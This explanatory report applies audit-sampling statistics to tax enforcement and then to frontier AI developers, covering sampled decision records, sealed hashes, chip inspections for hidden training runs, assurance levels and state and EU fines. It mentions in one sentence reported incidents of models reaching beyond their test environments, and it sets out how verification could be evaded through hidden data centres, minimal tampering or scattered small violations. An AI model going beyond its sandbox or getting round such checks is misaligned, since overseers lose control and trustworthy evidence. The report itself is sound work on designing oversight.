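If an audit of n records finds no violations, the 95 percent upper limit on the violation rate is the v at which (1 − v)^n equals 0.05. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − v) is about −3, and for small v, ln(1 − v) is close to −v, so v is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had an adverse event, for samples of more than 30. Ruling out a violation rate above 1 percent at this confidence level takes 299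 clean records.

The rule assumes that auditors find every violation in the records they check. If they find only a share d, a clean sample limits v × d instead of v, and the upper limit rises to about 3/(n × d):

| Clean records | Limit if auditors find every violation | Limit at an 80% detection rate | Limit at a 50% detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.25% | 2.0% |
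| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.60% |

If auditors detect 80 percent of violations, they need 74 clean records instead of 59 to rule out a violation rate above 5 percent, and 373 instead of 299 to rule out a rate above 1 percent. If they cannot detect a violation at all, no number of clean records is evidence against it.

Vets have the same problem when they try to show that a country is free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, point out that absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal. The simple calculation assumes that the test is perfect and that every animal has the same risk of infection and the same chance of being selected. They say these assumptions usually fail.

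Records from the same firm also tend to resemble each other, so 300 records from 15 firms are weaker evidence than one record from each of 300 firms. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of animals sampled per herd and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are. With 20 animals per herd and a ρ of 0.09, a survey that would need 545 independent animals needs 1,477. If records from the same firm were equally alike, 299 clean records, taken 20 per firm, would provide as much evidence as about 110 independent ones, and the upper limit would be 2.7 percent instead of 1 percent.

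The limit should be lower when a missed violation could do more harm. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* (Calistri, De Clercq and colleagues, 2020) suggests a threshold of 3.5 percent for showing that a country is free of this cattle disease, but 0.042 percent for catching a new outbreak early. With a perfect test, the 3/n rule requires about 86 clean results to meet the first threshold and 7,100 to meet the second.

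The upper limit is higher than the best estimate of the violation rate. An authority that finds 299 clean records and plans for a 1 percent rate among 100,000 participants will prepare for 1,000 violators, though there may be none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the data with what is already known. The best estimate then depends on the starting assumption. After 299 clean records, two standard assumptions, both meant to be neutral, give 0.33 and 0.17 percent.

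A single violation also does not prove that the rate is high. One violation in 59 records raises the upper limit from 5 to about 7.8 percent, but the true rate could still be well below 1 percent.

### Designs that isolate deterrence

To measure deterrence, an authority has to compare people who face different threats of audit but are otherwise alike. A low violation rate, even if accurately measured, does not show that audits deter, because people might have complied without audits.

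The best way to measure deterrence is to vary the audit rate at random. An authority could announce a 2 percent rate in a random half of its districts and keep the other half at 1 percent. It must measure violations the same way everywhere, for instance with an equal number of random audits in each half. If it counts the violations found by all its audits, the districts with more audits will appear to have more violations. Like the Indonesian and Brazilian experiments, this design measures only the effect of raising a rate, and accountants with clients in both halves may make the difference harder to detect.

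Random letters are much cheaper, but they show how people respond to a message, not how they would respond to more audits. Letters can also affect people who don't receive them. *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which the neighbours of people who received an enforcement letter also became more likely to comply. If those neighbours are the comparison group, the experiment will understate the effect. An authority can avoid this by leaving some neighbourhoods without letters and using them for comparison.

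A new programme can measure how much the first audits deter violations, which an established one cannot easily do. If it starts in a few districts at a time, in random order, the districts still waiting show what happens without audits. If officials choose the order, they will probably begin with the worst districts, where violations might have fallen anyway. The comparison ends when the last district joins, so it may miss slow changes, such as participants learning how rare audits are. It may also understate the effect of audits if people in the waiting districts start complying early.

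Comparing audited with unaudited participants measures only specific deterrence, the effect of having been audited. Suppose the threat of an audit cuts the violation rate among all participants from 40 to 20 percent, and being audited has no further effect. Both groups will have a rate of 20 percent, so the comparison will show no effect.

Even specific deterrence is easy to overstate without a randomly chosen comparison group. In *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019) studied about 310,000 Norwegian taxpayers who had claimed large deductions. The tax authority audited 15,000 of them, chosen at random. The average claim among the rest fell from 49,091 to 29,615 kroner in two years, largely because unusually high claims returned to normal. The audits lowered claims by only a little over 2,000 kroner a year in that time. Comparing the audited group's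 claims before and after the audits would have made the effect look about ten times as large.

Where nobody has run an experiment, researchers can study past changes in audit rates. The audit rate for US individuals fell from 1 percent in 2008 to 0.5 percent in 2014. It fell by almost 80 percent for people with no self-employment and incomes between $200,000 and $1 million, but rose by 12 percent for some people with small businesses. Plumley and colleagues compared these changes with the misreporting found in random audits, allowing time for news of the rates to spread. They estimate that each dollar spent on audits brought in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from the wider population.

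These figures come from a working paper and depend heavily on the statistical model. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Plumley, Rodriguez and Grana, 2024), an earlier draft, put the indirect return at $10 to $13. Other changes affecting the same groups in those years, such as the effects of the 2008 recession, could also distort the result.

Most of the audits were risk-based, but the estimate is still relevant to programmes with low sampling rates because it concerns a change between 1 and 0.5 percent. If it is right, halving an already low rate reduces compliance. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment in Uruguay, where firms ignored differences in the stated chance of an audit. The experiment deserves more weight on the effect of stated odds because it assigned them at random, but it did not test a lasting change in real audits.

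### How many audits an experiment needs

Suppose 2 percent of 100,000 participants break a rule each year, and auditors detect 80 percent of the violations in the cases they examine. The authority wants to know whether a yearly letter cuts violations by a quarter, to 1.5 percent. It sends the letter to a random half of the participants and audits 500 people from each half every year. In the first year it can expect to find about eight violations in the half without letters and six in the half with them, a difference that will often arise by chance.

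To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of audits needed in each half is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of audits that find a violation, 1.6 and 1.2 percent in the example. Each half needs about 13,500 audits. At 1,000 audits a year the experiment would take 27 years, and the letters would have to stay equally effective throughout. To finish in one year at a 1 percent sampling rate, the programme would need 2.7 million participants.

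| Violation rate without letters | With letters | Audits needed in each half | Years at 1,000 audits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 13,500 | 27 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,900 | 6 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2,600 | 5 |
| 30% | 22.5% | 720 | 1.4 |

If an authority stops after three years and finds no significant difference, the letters may still have reduced violations. Even if its results matched the true rates exactly, its margin of error would range from a rise of about half a percentage point in the violation rate to a fall of about one and a half points, or three-quarters of all violations.

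The experiment is much quicker if the authority can observe everyone. If satellite images detect 80 percent of violations on every farm, each half supplies 50,000 observations in one year, far more than the 13,500 needed. Tax researchers gain a similar advantage by studying the amounts that everyone declares. Assigning whole districts instead of individuals makes the experiment slower. If participants in a district are as alike as the animals in the cattle survey, and the authority audits 20 in each district, the experiment takes 73 years instead of 27.

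A small programme with rare violations may therefore never be able to measure its deterrent effect, but it can measure its detection rate and pool its results with those of similar programmes.

### What to report

Programmes often report the figures that are easiest to count:

| Common measure | Why it misleads | What to report instead |
|---|---|---|
| Audits completed | Rewards quick, shallow audits | The detection rate, measured with repeat audits or planted violations |
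| Violations found | Rises with better targeting, and falls when inspectors miss more | The violation rate in random audits alone, corrected for the detection rate, with a margin of error |
| Money recovered | Would be zero if the audits deterred everyone | Any measured change in compliance among people not audited, with a margin of error |

Money recovered can mislead even as a record of what auditors achieved. If an authority announces $100 million in extra tax and the final amount is only 63 percent of that, as in the US audits, it has overstated the result by $37 million. It should report penalties and repayments only once they are final, along with the sanction rate and the follow-up delay. It should also report the number of participants, so that readers can see whether compliance rose because participants changed their conduct or because some left.

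A useful annual report might state that 1,000 random audits found 12 violations and that auditors found 40 of 50 planted ones. The estimated violation rate is then 1.5 percent, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.6 percent, or slightly wider after allowing for uncertainty about the detection rate. If next year's estimate is 1.2 percent, readers can see that the change is too small to count as evidence of deterrence.

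## Frontier AI developers: what to sample and how much

Tax authorities check a small share of millions of people, but only a handful of companies train frontier AI models. If an authority audited six developers at a rate of 1 percent a year, it would carry out about one audit every 17 years.

Auditing one developer a year, chosen by lot, would still leave long gaps between audits of the same developer. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) shows that, with one random audit per round, a given target waits on average as many rounds as there are targets. With six developers and yearly audits, the average wait is six years, and any one developer has a one in three chance of going unaudited throughout a six-year period. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that a major new model comes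 out roughly every 110 days, so about 20 could appear in six years.

The authority can avoid these gaps by auditing every developer every year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderately thorough one $1 million or more, though they call these estimates loose. Six audits at $1 million each would cost about as much as 1,000 face-to-face tax audits in the United States.

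But no audit can examine everything a developer does in a year, so the authority has to sample inside each company.

### What there is to sample

An auditor can draw from lists of decisions, records, model versions, training runs (the computing jobs that produce models) or AI chips (the specialised processors that do the computing). Each list can test different safety commitments:

| Unit | Commitment it can test | Who holds the list | How a missing entry could come to light |
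|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions, such as approving a release, waiving a test or loosening a filter | To follow the developer's own approval rules | The developer's safety and product teams | The live system contains a change that nobody approved |
| Records, such as test results, incident reports and access logs | To test models, report incidents and restrict access | The teams and computer systems that create them | Staff or customers describe an incident that is not in the files |
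| Model versions, including those used only inside the company | To test each model before use and keep its safeguards on | The developer's register of models | A model in use does not match any version on the register |
| Training runs | To report or limit large runs | The developer's computing department | The listed runs do not account for all the work the chips did |
| Chips | To stay within an agreed limit on training | The developer, chip makers and data centre operators | Sales records show more chips than the developer declared |

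The public version of a developer's best-known model is the easiest to audit, but it may also behave better than the developer's other systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers also keep internal research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit that covers only the public model can therefore give a false picture of the company, even if its findings about that model are correct.

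A list of models is not enough either, because a small change to the surrounding system can make the same model riskier. Brundage and colleagues cite connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter. A list of decisions would include such changes.

Major releases and the largest training runs are so few that auditors should examine all of them. Sampling makes sense for things a developer has in large numbers, such as everyday decisions, log entries and chips.

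How often to sample depends on how quickly the results go out of date. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of the company's governance. Results about the model go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Auditors may have to repeat a test of the model's refusals after the next update. Governance changes slowly, so a yearly sample of decisions may be enough to judge whether a developer follows its approval rules.

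### Entries missing from the list

The US farm agencies left ten states out of their sampling data, apparently by accident. A developer with something to hide could leave out an entry on purpose, and it holds most of the lists that auditors would sample from.

Auditors can test whether a list is complete by picking changes they can see in the live system, or events that staff mention in interviews, and looking for the matching entries. If 5 percent of changes have no entry, a random check of 60 changes has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing entry. This works only if the auditors get the changes from a source that the people keeping the list do not control.

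Incomplete lists of facilities weakened early nuclear inspections. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), international inspections to check that countries were not building nuclear weapons at first concentrated on the facilities those countries had declared. They repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite being inspected.

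Governments then made it easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious sites, often on tips from intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, although few countries are known to have tested it.

### Sixty decisions out of 2,000

Imagine a developer that makes 2,000 decisions a year covered by its safety commitments. Auditors draw 60 of them at random, or 3 percent, and compare each with the rules and the evidence available at the time. Their chance of catching at least one breach depends on how many there are and how many they recognise:

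| Breaches among 2,000 decisions | 60 drawn, auditors recognise every breach they see | 60 drawn, auditors recognise half | 200 drawn, auditors recognise every breach they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 46% | 26% | 88% |
| 100 | 96% | 78% | Over 99.9% |

These figures come from the earlier formula for the chance of catching at least one of several violations, adjusted because auditors do not draw the same decision twice.

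A sample of sixty decisions is therefore enough to expose a developer that routinely ignores its rules, but it has a 97 percent chance of missing a single grave breach. If a developer's only breach is approving one dangerous model without the required tests, auditors would have to sample 1,000 decisions to have an even chance of finding it. They might also find it only after someone has misused the model, when a penalty cannot undo the harm.

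Auditors should instead decide in advance which kinds of decision could do great harm and check every decision of those kinds, if possible before it takes effect. If 40 of the 2,000 decisions are of these kinds, auditors with time for 60 can check all 40 and draw the other 20 at random from the remaining 1,960. They would then miss a grave breach among the 40 only if they failed to recognise it.

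The drawback is weaker control of everyday decisions. With 20 breaches among the 1,960, the chance of catching at least one falls from 46 to about 19 percent. The 20 random checks are still worth doing because they may reveal that somebody has labelled a dangerous decision as routine.

If a random sample of 60 decisions contained no breaches, the full 2,000 could still contain almost 100, by the earlier calculation for clean samples.

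*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar approach for research inside AI developers, with auditors examining selected experiments, components and changes. It calculates that if 25 percent of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1 percent would fail, the same chance requires 459 audits per quarter.

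When failure rates are low, the paper therefore recommends looking for warning signs, such as evidence that no human reviewed the work. It also recommends keeping some audits random, or spreading them across the company's departments, so that auditors can follow trends.

Auditors may find it harder to recognise a breach than to draw a sample that includes one. A decision file can contain a signed form and a good test result even if the test was badly designed or the developer ran it several times and kept the best score. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own tests, which could expose selective reporting that they would miss by only reading the file.

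### Sealing the records before the draw

If a developer learns which records the auditors have drawn before it hands them over, it can alter them. To detect this, the auditors can require the developer to send them a hash of every record when it creates the record. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. When the auditors later draw records at random, any record that no longer matches its hash has changed.

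*ReplayAudit* (2026) uses this method to check fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. The company training the model seals a record of each training step, and auditors pick steps at random and repeat them. The chance of catching a violation follows the same formula as in the 2,000-decision example, provided the company seals the records before it can predict which steps the auditors will pick.

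*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar prototype, AFTUNE, built for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they are not allowed to see. It works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks and records the state of the model at the edges of each block. The customer chooses blocks to check, and a protected area of the cloud company's hardware recalculates them without revealing the model. For the largest model tested, keeping the records made training 11 to 28 percent slower, depending on block size.

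If the cloud company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten, the chance of catching it is about 65 percent. If it tampers with only one block, the chance is 1 percent. Jin and colleagues observe that a cheat who understands the system would tamper with as few blocks as possible.

Sealing stops a developer from changing its records later, but it doesn't ensure that the records were accurate to begin with or reveal a training run that nobody recorded. A regulator would also know less than AFTUNE's customers, who supply the training data themselves and so know what the result should be based on.

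For decision records, the method needs no special hardware. A developer could send the authority one hash of its decision log every evening, which would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about the log's contents. The developer could not then rewrite or backdate an approval without detection.

### Sampling chips to find a large training run

A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it leaves traces in many places. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using this to check whether a company or country had broken a limit on training. Each chip would save evidence of its work at random times, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips.

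With the letters changed to avoid confusion with earlier formulas, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

n ≥ [ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × M)))] × (M / T)

The terms are:

- n is the number of chips to inspect in each period.
- P is the desired chance of catching the run.
- H is the size of the run, in calculations.
- a is the number of calculations one chip can do in a day.
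- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of times a day that a chip saves evidence.
- M is the length of the monitoring period in days.

H / (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C gives the share of the developer's chips involved. The term with e is the chance that a chip saves evidence at least once during the monitoring period.

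In one of Shavit's examples, a developer that owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips carries out a forbidden run of 9.9 × 10^24 calculations. Spread over a year, the run needs at least 314 chips, or 0.314 percent of the total. If each chip saves evidence every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of doing so within a 30-day monitoring period. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3 percent chance of exposing the run.

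Inspecting 771 chips a year, or 0.77 percent of the total, would give inspectors a 90 percent chance of examining at least one that exposes the violation. That is about 63 chips every 30 days. A low sampling rate works here because the violation is on hundreds of chips, whereas a single bad decision may appear in only one file.

Using more chips to finish sooner would not help the developer much. It would need about 3,800 chips to complete the run in 30 days, and that month's 63 inspections would still have a roughly 90 percent chance of catching one of them.

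The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the size of the run. With the same 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that a run about 13 times as large would take only 60 inspections a year, while one about a quarter of the size would take nearly 3,000. Faster chips require more inspections, because fewer of them can do the same work. If each chip were three times as fast, the 771 inspections would rise to about 2,300.

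The 90 percent figure also applies only to runs that reach at least twice the permitted size. Evidence saved before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. Catching a run that exceeded the limit by 50 percent would take about twice as many inspections.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

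Chip sampling cannot control small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these methods took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide.

### The hardware this would need

Shavit describes the proposal as a high-level design. The chip's built-in software would have to interrupt processing at random moments, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory to the developer's storage, and save a hash of that copy where the developer could not alter it. The chip would also have to prove that it was running this software and not an older version without the recording function.

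An inspector would then check the chip's serial number, read the saved hashes and look for signs of physical tampering. The developer would have to explain each hash by producing a record of the training data and settings behind it. The inspector would need a way to confirm that training with the recorded data and settings would have produced the saved copy, without repeating the whole run or learning the developer's secrets. When Shavit wrote, nobody had a proven method for this.

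The inspectors would also need a complete list of chips. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands that lacked some of the necessary features, and governments may be unable to find them all. Some newer chips would have to be exempt as well, because there was no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

Much of this was still missing in April 2026. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and judged that Shavit's method of proving how a model was trained still needed research and development. NVIDIA's H100 can prove which software it is running, but its protected mode did not yet cover the large groups of chips that train frontier models.

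Chips that count their own calculations had no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A register of chips is closer to being ready, since it needs engineering work but no new science.

Other researchers are trying to monitor chips from outside, which might work with chips already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data passing through the network of an AI data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines network recording with random checks of records that the developer has already sealed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that chips draw to check what a developer has declared, and its test data include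 training hidden inside work declared as something else.

Signals like these can produce many false alarms. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use, but that nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. If such software wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent jobs, and one job in 1,000 was a forbidden training run, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each forbidden run it caught. The software would be more useful for choosing which jobs to inspect than for proving a violation.

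An authority could also add up the computing that a developer declares and compare it with what its chips could have done, but the accounts would have to be very accurate to reveal an undeclared run. A developer with 100,000 H100 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and Shavit's run of 9.9 × 10^24 calculations takes about 115,000 of them, or 0.3 percent. Even the run 13 times as large takes only 4 percent, so it could go unnoticed if the accounts had a 5 percent margin of error.

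For now, regulators rely on what developers tell them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all used computing figures reported by developers, without an independent technical way to check them.

### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI developers into four assurance levels, according to how much a reader can rely on the conclusion:

| Level | Typical length | What it can reveal | What it can miss | When it might be possible, as judged in January 2026 |
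|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safety documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
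| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible and that the dates depended on large investments starting soon.

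Auditors who sample 60 of 2,000 decisions are working at roughly level 2. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at this level assume the areas they sample are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them. If the auditors sample at random, they don't have to assume that the sampled decisions are typical of the list. But they still have to trust that the list is complete, and doing without that trust is much of what makes levels 3 and 4 so difficult.

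Short-notice inspections of buildings belong to level 4 in this scheme, along with several independent audit teams and checks for tampered hardware, but Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today. Both can be right, because an inspector can already enter a data centre but cannot tell by looking whether its chips are training a forbidden model.

An authority can make unannounced visits before level 4, as long as it uses them to check things an inspector can see, like the staff lists in Oslo. At an AI developer, inspectors could check who can open the files containing a model's weights (its parameters, which are all a thief needs to run a copy), or whether the monitoring the company promised is switched on. A developer could fix problems like these before an announced visit. Surprise matters less for sealed records, which the developer cannot change.

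Audit dates should be random, with a chance of a second visit, so that a developer never knows it will be free of audits for the rest of the year.

A legal right to inspect at short notice may also go unused. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. Demanding one amounts to an accusation. If sites were chosen at random, a visit would not imply that anyone suspected the company.

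### The weakest check

A developer that wants to break a rule can choose where to do it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that a system of checks is therefore only as strong as its weakest part. They list four things that inspectors must establish:

- The developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
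- The known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what the developer declared.
- There are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

If the chances of catching a violation at these four points are 90, 80, 60 and 10 percent, a well-informed violator will choose the last, a hidden data centre. Raising the 90 percent to 99 percent would make no difference to that violator. Adding an independent check that finds half of all hidden data centres would raise the 10 percent to 55 percent.

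Baker and colleagues propose six types of check that could reinforce one another in this way. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. They outline plausible answers to every problem they identified, but say that violators could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their report is a working paper and had not been formally peer reviewed.

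They note an exception to the weakest-point rule. A violator might combine small violations at several points, for example by using some undeclared computing in a known data centre and some in a hidden one. Each violation could be too small to stand out. They also warn that random sampling may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise.

The rule applies less to careless developers, because they don't choose where to fail. A company that skips a required test under deadline pressure will probably leave the evidence in its ordinary files, where the authority may find it by sampling decisions at random, even if it cannot detect a secret data centre. An authority that mainly expects carelessness can therefore start with decision records, which it can sample now. One that expects deliberate concealment should first find out how many chips each developer has and where they are.

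## Frontier AI developers: penalties, follow-up and other forms of checking

An auditor who finds a breach at an AI developer usually has no power to punish it. In the three US states with frontier AI laws, only the attorney general can sue for a fine over a broken safety commitment. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in every 26 minutes.

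### Who may check developers, and what a breach can cost

The laws of California, New York and Illinois follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their strictest duties apply to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state and must not make misleading statements about their risks.

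The duties and penalties of the three state laws appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's AI Act and a voluntary accord at the White House add two more sets of rules:

| Rules | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
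|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State officials review incident reports; no audit required | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new state office reviews incident reports; no audit required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A private auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
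| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 for fines |
| White House accord | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board | None | 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor |

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws were tougher. California cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York reduced its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. One draft of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. The final law does not require them.

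California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which developers need not use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits that assess compliance with state law, and they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Virginia is studying a similar scheme, according to DLA Piper (2026).

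Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish the report and send it to the state within 30 days of receiving it, after removing trade secrets and other sensitive material. The Act allows redactions even if the attorney general asks for the report, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing all the evidence.

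The Act does not require random sampling or unannounced visits, although an auditor could use random sampling. The required audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents to the state.

The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It normally needs a reason to step in, so these evaluations are closer to risk-based audits than to random ones. The AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

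President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The National Law Review notes that the accord is not legally binding, sets no standards for auditors and does not require companies to publish the results.

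On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. A company that misses these dates faces no penalty.

### What the fines can deter

If the chance of a penalty is 10 percent, a $1 million fine outweighs gains of up to $100,000 from a violation. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. At the same 10 percent chance, that fine outweighs gains of up to $60 million.

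| Chance of a penalty | Gain outweighed by a $1 million fine | By a $3 million fine | By a $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $6 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $600 million |

Suppose a developer skips a required safety test and releases a model three weeks early. If the model adds 10 percent to $20 billion of yearly revenue, those three weeks bring in about $115 million. If half of that is profit, the developer gains about $58 million. A 10 percent chance of the largest European fine would just outweigh that gain. The state fines are too small to outweigh it even if the developer were certain to pay, so more audits cannot solve that problem.

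A 10 percent chance of a fine may also be optimistic. The chance would be that high if auditors examined every high-stakes decision and recognised half of the breaches, and one in five recognised breaches led to a fine. At the same rates, an everyday decision with a 3 percent chance of selection would carry a 0.3 percent chance of a fine, and a $1 million fine would outweigh only gains below $3,000.

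The state fines could be larger if courts counted each decision separately. A developer that broke its framework in 20 decisions could then owe Illinois up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 19, or $58 million in total. The Act does not define a violation, so this will remain uncertain until a court rules on it. The actual fine could also be lower, since it depends on how severe the violation was.

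Fixed fines deter less as companies grow. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that turnover, the largest European fine would be about $1.95 billion, while the state fines would stay the same.

### Losses outside the law

Exposure can cost a developer far more than a fine. If a scandal drove away customers worth 1 percent of $20 billion in revenue, and half of that lost revenue would have been profit, the developer would lose $100 million. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss is $10 million, or 100 times the expected loss from an equally likely $1 million fine. Investors could lose even more, since a 0.1 percent fall in the value of a $700 billion company is $700 million. Researchers who joined a developer because they trusted its safety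 promises might also leave.

These losses are uncertain, however, and customers have few alternatives. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models reached beyond their test environments. A customer who left one of them over such an incident might move to another with a similar record.

A violation might also lead to stricter laws, but these would affect every developer. If six developers shared the cost of a new law equally, the one whose violation caused it would pay only a sixth. The threat of regulation therefore gives developers a reason to watch one another, but deters each of them less than the law's total cost suggests.

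Customers, staff and investors can react to audit findings only if they learn about them. Illinois's requirement to publish audit reports may therefore deter more than its fine, provided the redacted reports still show what went wrong. Under the accord, a company could keep a damning audit private.

### How developers have kept earlier promises

Fifteen AI companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. A company scored a point for each test it met according to documents it had published by the end of 2024.

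The average score was 54 percent, and scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

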